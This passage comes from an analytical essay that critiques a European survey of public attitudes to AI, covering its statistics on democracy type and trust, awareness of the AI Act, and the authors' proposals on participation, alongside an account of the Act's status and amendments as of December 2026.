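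The part about skills conflicts with PAICE's own data. In Spain, 82.9% of respondents rated their digital skills as intermediate or better, as did 79.8% in Italy, the highest shares of the eight countries. Germany and France had the largest shares who felt less competent, at 34.5% and 31.7%. These panel members may not have been typical, but the approval figures come from the same people. If the Spanish and Italian respondents felt digitally skilled, a lack of skills can't explain why they liked AI.

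The hypothesis also has to account for the finding that, within the sample, people with better digital skills approved of AI more. This pattern can reverse when countries are compared, but then something else about the countries must explain the reversal, and the researchers would need to identify it.

Wealth fits the grouping better, since it separates the two sets of four countries perfectly. But Scantamburlo and her colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and many other things vary with wealth across Europe. PAICE had no question about what respondents expected AI to do for them or their country, so the idea of AI as an equalising force remains a guess.

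### Full and flawed democracies

Pham and colleagues, including Scantamburlo, compared the same respondents by their country's type of democracy. They used the Democracy Index, in which the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, participation and political culture. Countries that score above 8 are "full" democracies, and those that score above 6 and up to 8 are "flawed" ones. On the 2022 index, Italy, Poland and Romania were flawed and the other five countries were full. The average approval score across the ten sectors was 3.85 in the flawed democracies and 3.54 in the full ones.

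Scantamburlo and her co-authors suggest three reasons for the difference. Citizens of full democracies may hold institutions to higher standards, and they may be more aware of risks such as bias and loss of privacy. Citizens of flawed democracies may hope that AI will make up for weak institutions, for instance by reducing corruption. The researchers did not test these explanations. Their measure of awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, but it covers how much people think various sectors use AI, not whether they know about its risks.

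The bigger problem is that the comparison involves only eight countries. Pham and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all respondents and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, and got a p-value below 0.0001. But the 4,006 respondents were not each assigned a type of democracy independently, because the roughly 500 in each country share a single label, along with the same language, economy and news media. The test shows that Italians, Poles and Romanians in the sample were more positive than the rest, but it can't show that their type of democracy was the reason.

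There are 56 ways to choose three countries out of eight, and four of them take all three from the more positive half. By this rough calculation, a random choice would produce a match this good about 7% of the time.

Spain is the clearest counterexample, because it counts as a full democracy in the reanalysis but its approval rate was close to Romania's. If Spain's average score was 3.85, the same as that of the flawed democracies, the other four full democracies must have averaged about 3.46. The gap between Spain and those four would then be larger than the gap between the two groups.

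Spain's label as a full or flawed democracy also depends on the year. VilaWeb's *The Economist degrades Spain to the category of flawed democracy* (2022) reports that Spain's score fell from 8.12 to 7.94 in the index for 2021, the year of the survey, while France stayed at 7.99. EIU's *Democracy index 2021* confirms the downgrade. Of the eight PAICE countries, only Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were full democracies that year, according to the lists in Eyes on Europe's *The fall of European democracies*. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in years as a limitation.

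With the 2021 labels, the flawed democracies would include both Spain and France, which were near opposite ends for approval. If Spain's average was 3.85 and France's was between 3.2 and 3.4, the difference between the groups would probably shrink from 0.31 points to about 0.2 to 0.3. The explanation would also be much less convincing, because France, the most sceptical country, would be in the group that is supposed to be more enthusiastic.

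### Problems with the trust results

Pham and colleagues also report more "trust in governmental entities" in flawed democracies, with an average of 3.82 versus 3.64. But this factor includes trust in companies too, so it can't support a conclusion about governments.

The averages don't match the survey. Weighted by the number of respondents, they come to 3.71 overall, but the answer shares in the original article give an average of only 3.41 for the six actors, or 3.39 for national governments and the EU alone. The same calculation gives matching results in both articles for the other three measures: 3.66 for approval, 3.60 for awareness and 3.95 for the importance of policy measures.

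The reported medians, 3.89 and 3.70, are also odd, because an average of six whole-number answers must be a multiple of one sixth, such as 3.67 or 3.83. Pham and colleagues may have used a weighted score or a different set of items for this column, but they don't say, and it is better not to use the figures until they do.

The abstract contradicts the results on the six policy measures. According to the abstract, confidence in these measures did not vary significantly between the two types of democracy. The table reports averages of 4.02 and 3.91 with a p-value of 0.0002, and lists the hypothesis of a difference as supported. The difference is statistically significant by the paper's own test, but it is only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. Both statements were already in the first version, *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (Pham, O'Sullivan and Mai, 2023).

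The type of democracy appears even less important in the article's statistical model. After accounting for attitude, awareness and personal traits, its coefficient was −0.056 for trust in the six actors and −0.041 for the policy measures, compared with 0.570 and 0.354 for attitude. Pham and colleagues also conclude that attitudes lead to trust by "different routes" in the two types of democracy, but they fitted one model to all 4,006 respondents. Finding different routes would require separate estimates for each group.

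### Different habits of answering?

Some of the gap in approval may arise because people in some countries give high ratings more readily, whatever the question. Neither article discusses this explanation. Romanians gave high ratings to nearly everything, including AI in general, laws, education and universities. The French gave the lowest ratings on three of those four (the article doesn't give their figure for laws).

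A tendency to give high or low ratings on every item can't fully explain the differences between countries. Germans were sceptical about AI but among the strongest supporters of laws, and Poles saw the least impact of AI on their lives but felt very comfortable with both scenarios. Researchers could estimate the effect of this tendency by comparing each respondent's approval with their average rating on all the other items. If Romania and France moved much closer together, there would be less of a difference for wealth or democracy to explain.

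## What did the authors conclude about the AI Act and public participation?

In June 2021, 65.6% of respondents had heard of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but only 29.8% had heard of the proposed AI Act and 28.3% of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. Scantamburlo and colleagues concluded that the public was disconnected from European AI policy. They recommended better media coverage, more education and more ways for citizens to take part in policymaking. Their case is strongest on people's knowledge of their rights. PAICE provides much weaker evidence that people want to take part, and none that participation would improve the law.

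### Who had heard of the rules?

The AI Act proposal was six to eight weeks old when respondents answered Q4, while the GDPR had applied for three years. It would be fairer to compare awareness of the proposal with awareness of the GDPR in early 2012, just after the Commission proposed it. Scantamburlo and colleagues accept that novelty explains part of the gap in awareness, but they also infer that public discussion of AI in the EU was "still remote from citizens' experience".

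Actual awareness of the proposal may have been lower than 29.8%. Q4 only asked for a yes or no, so respondents could claim to recognise any title that sounded plausible. About as many people said they knew the new proposal as the Ethics Guidelines, which had been out for more than two years. Either press coverage of the proposal or guessing could explain that. Adding an invented initiative to the list would have shown how many people were guessing.

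### From ignorance of the law to a case for participation

The authors start their argument by noting that three quarters of respondents considered laws on AI important, but about 70% had not heard of the law the EU was preparing. The two shares add up to 146.2%, so at least 46.2% of the sample must have valued laws without knowing of the proposal. Scantamburlo and colleagues include this among their "implicit contradictions", but the two positions are compatible, since someone may want a law precisely because they think nobody is writing one.

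The authors argue that people who know little about the rules that protect them will not know what rights they have or notice when somebody violates them. The adopted Act partly supports this argument, because it includes rights that protect people only if someone uses them. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems, and Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the authorities. But most of the Act's duties fall on companies and public bodies, and authorities can enforce these to protect people even if the public has never heard of the Act.

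The authors argue that laws and policies work better when citizens join the public discussion and understand the issues. They cite a 2009 law review article by W. Funk, which discusses three examples from administrative law. The PAICE survey can't support this claim, since it measured neither participation nor the success of any law.

Scantamburlo and colleagues cite the GDPR as an example of how to do better. It followed a directive and national privacy laws, came with a large information campaign, and gave companies two years to prepare, from 2016 to 2018. They find it unsurprising that privacy, the subject of the best-known EU law, was also among respondents' top ethical priorities. The publicity may have made people care more about privacy, but people who already cared may also have paid more attention to the GDPR.

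### Criticism of the risk categories

In the accepted version, Scantamburlo and colleagues also report criticisms of the AI Act that do not appear in the introduction to their 2023 preprint. One is that the Act's risk categories may not fully reflect what AI systems can do and how they affect people. Another, from a 2024 article by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, is that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Officials may decide that a system's risks are acceptable, but that doesn't make the system trustworthy or mean that the public trusts it.

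The authors also cite Smuha and colleagues, who argued in a 2021 response to the proposal that most of the responsibility falls on providers, the companies that develop AI systems. The survey's authors conclude that lawmakers need to consider the interests of everyone affected, including citizens, before they apply the rules. The point about providers is now partly out of date, because the adopted Act also gives duties to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. For example, some deployers must assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights.

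PAICE had no questions about risk categories, so these criticisms are based on other people's legal analysis. Respondents could approve of AI in healthcare without saying which medical errors they would tolerate.

### How the adopted Act treats the uses in the survey

Scantamburlo and colleagues did not make the following comparison between their results and the Act's treatment of each use. Where PAICE had no separate question about a use, the approval figure is for the whole sector.

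| Use described in PAICE | Opinion in 2021 | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring CVs | 44.7% comfortable | High-risk |
| Support for loan decisions | 62.0% approved of AI in finance | Credit scoring that can deny people a loan is high-risk |
| Forecasting where crime is likely | 67.0% approved of AI in law enforcement | Outside the ban on predicting crimes by individuals |
| Automated weapons, military cybersecurity | 57.7% approved of AI in the military | Excluded if the use is exclusively military |
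| Smart meter that gives advice | 58.3% comfortable | Probably not high-risk |

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The law is therefore strict about a use that respondents were unusually reluctant about.

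In policing, the Act bans assessments of the risk that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exclude location-based crime prediction from this ban. According to the law firm Freshfields, that exception ends where someone uses location data to profile a person. PAICE's example was a forecast by area, so the Act doesn't ban it. Respondents' approval of the example doesn't show that they oppose the ban, because PAICE had no question about predictions concerning individuals.

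Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Military AI is therefore largely outside the Act, even though the military was among the three sectors with the lowest approval in the survey. The exclusion has more to do with the division of powers between the EU and its member states than with public opinion.

The smart meter would probably avoid the high-risk rules because it only gives advice. Under amendments from 2026, systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance or optimisation do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

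The Act's categories therefore match public approval only loosely. There is no reason they should match it closely, because they are meant to reflect possible harm, and a popular use of AI can still harm people when it leads to wrong decisions about them.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The first bans and an AI literacy requirement took effect in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

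The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026).

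The delay is partly because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies can use to show compliance. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament lists the rest as still under development.

Job applicants may have to wait even longer for protection. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using old CV software after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements, though other laws, including the GDPR, would still apply.

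The changes also tightened the law by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time.

The delay gives the EU more time to inform people, but postponing a law does not by itself make it better known. Companies will have three years and four months between the Act's entry into force and the start of its rules on hiring software, compared with two years for the GDPR. However, the GDPR's lead time came with a large publicity campaign.

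### A weaker duty on AI literacy

The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as described in the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The amended Article 4 only requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The Commission and national governments must support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples to help.

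The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, says in *AI literacy* that the duty covers organisations of every size and extends to contractors. It doesn't cover the general public. A recruiter who uses CV software should receive some training or guidance, but an applicant the software rejects isn't entitled to any. Even the stricter version would have done little about the problem Scantamburlo and colleagues describe, which is that citizens don't know the rules or their own rights.

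### What the authors recommend

The authors say people approve of a technology that is "hyped, but poorly known," so they want more research on how the media cover AI, training for science and technology journalists, and reliable information from public institutions in national languages. They worry that fictional or utopian stories lead people to overestimate AI. But language models have improved greatly since they wrote, so "realistic expectations" of AI are now much higher. Information campaigns would need frequent updates to avoid teaching people out-of-date limits.

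To improve participation, they recommend evaluating the EU's existing platforms, including the European AI Alliance, a forum for people with an interest in AI policy. They also propose informing particular audiences, such as children and older people, about risks and EU rules, and holding local events for those whom current debates don't reach. Face-to-face events make sense because people without digital skills are unlikely to join an online forum about AI.

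The authors want to teach more people about AI and find out who feels anxious about existing courses or can't use them. Free online courses may exclude workers with little schooling or few digital skills, and courses from large technology companies may shape how people think about the industry. The authors would also add more humanities to computer science degrees and change academic incentives that discourage work across disciplines. These two changes may improve research, but PAICE had no questions about either, so they don't follow from its results.

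### The paradox of participation

Scantamburlo and colleagues warn of a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include people in a process but the structures those people wanted to change stay the same. They cite Frances Cleaver's 1999 critique of participatory development projects and a 2022 paper by Marie-Therese Png on the role of the global South in AI governance. A ministry might, for example, invite citizens to discuss a draft law, publish their comments and then pass the draft unaltered.

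The Commission held a public consultation on its White Paper on AI from February to June 2020, before it proposed the Act. The authors object that consultations on specific proposals reveal little about what people think of AI in general. A survey can reach people who would never answer a consultation, but it gives them less room to reply. PAICE respondents, for example, could rate six policy measures but not propose others.

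The authors don't show that the White Paper consultation was an example of the paradox. To do so, they would have to trace which comments changed the proposal and who made them. They call for an evaluation of existing platforms, which could lead to such a study if the evaluation measured influence as well as attendance.

The authors' own warning applies to their other two proposals on participation. Leaflets and local events inform people, but they don't oblige anyone in Brussels to change a rule or explain why it stayed the same, so citizens could attend every event without affecting the law. A stronger proposal would specify which decisions remain open, who must respond to the public's suggestions, and by when.

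### Do people want to take part?

Of the six measures in Q12, respondents rated the one that included consultation lowest, though 64.4% still considered it important. Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest that the low rating may reflect hesitancy about joining the innovation process, especially among people who feel less competent.

The item is a poor test of this. It combined consultation with diverse design teams, so respondents who liked only one could not say so. It also concerned consulting stakeholders during the life of an AI product, not citizens' role in making laws. Even a clear preference for expert monitoring over consultation would not necessarily mean hesitancy, since people may reasonably want somebody competent to do the work for them.

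In the survey, 71.4% agreed that better education about AI would improve their trust, and 61% said they would be interested in a free course. The authors describe this interest as a "low appetite" for AI education. But 61% is a clear majority, and people can value education without having time for a course. Actual enrolment would presumably be much lower, though, because saying yes in a survey requires no commitment.

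A more serious problem is that people who rated their own knowledge of AI as low were less interested in the course. Only about half of them wanted it. They made up 49.5% of the sample, so they contributed roughly 25 of the 61 percentage points of overall interest. The other 36 points came from people with at least intermediate knowledge, about 72% of whom must have been interested. If everyone who said yes enrolled, about three in five students would come from this better-informed half, and the course could widen the gap in knowledge. The difference in interest supports the authors' case for targeted and local teaching much better than the overall figure does.

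### Is the public "misguided"?

Scantamburlo and colleagues call public perception of AI "misguided" but ask policymakers to give more weight to people's views. If those views are misguided, it isn't obvious why a legislator should follow them.

The authors arguably treat disagreement as ignorance. They take respondents' support for laws and education as a guide to policy. But when respondents gave low priority to AI's environmental impact, the authors recommended raising awareness, and when respondents rated consultation below other measures, the authors suspected hesitancy. Some respondents may have understood the issues and had different priorities. If experts explain away only the answers they dislike, they can find public support for whatever they already favour.

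The authors could reply that participation can inform people, so poorly informed opinions are a reason to involve the public earlier. Policymakers should then listen to the views people form after hearing the arguments. This reply would make the two positions consistent, but it also means that the 2021 survey answers deserve less weight than the article sometimes gives them.

PAICE provides a little evidence for this reply. During the questionnaire, the share of respondents who thought AI affected their daily lives rose by 8.8 percentage points, which Scantamburlo and colleagues report as 10. At least about 350 of the 4,006 respondents must have moved to a higher answer, and others may have moved to a lower one.

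By then, the questions had named many products and sectors that use AI, so some respondents probably recognised technology they already used. Others may have inferred from 20 minutes of questions that AI must be important. Without a comparison group, the survey can't distinguish what respondents learned from what the questions suggested to them. The team also repeated only the question on impact, and respondents could notice AI more often without becoming better at judging how to regulate it.

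Repeating the questions on approval and laws would have shown whether those opinions changed too. Researchers could go further by setting up a citizens' panel, giving its members balanced evidence and time to debate, and then comparing their views on specific rules with those of a similar group that did not take part.
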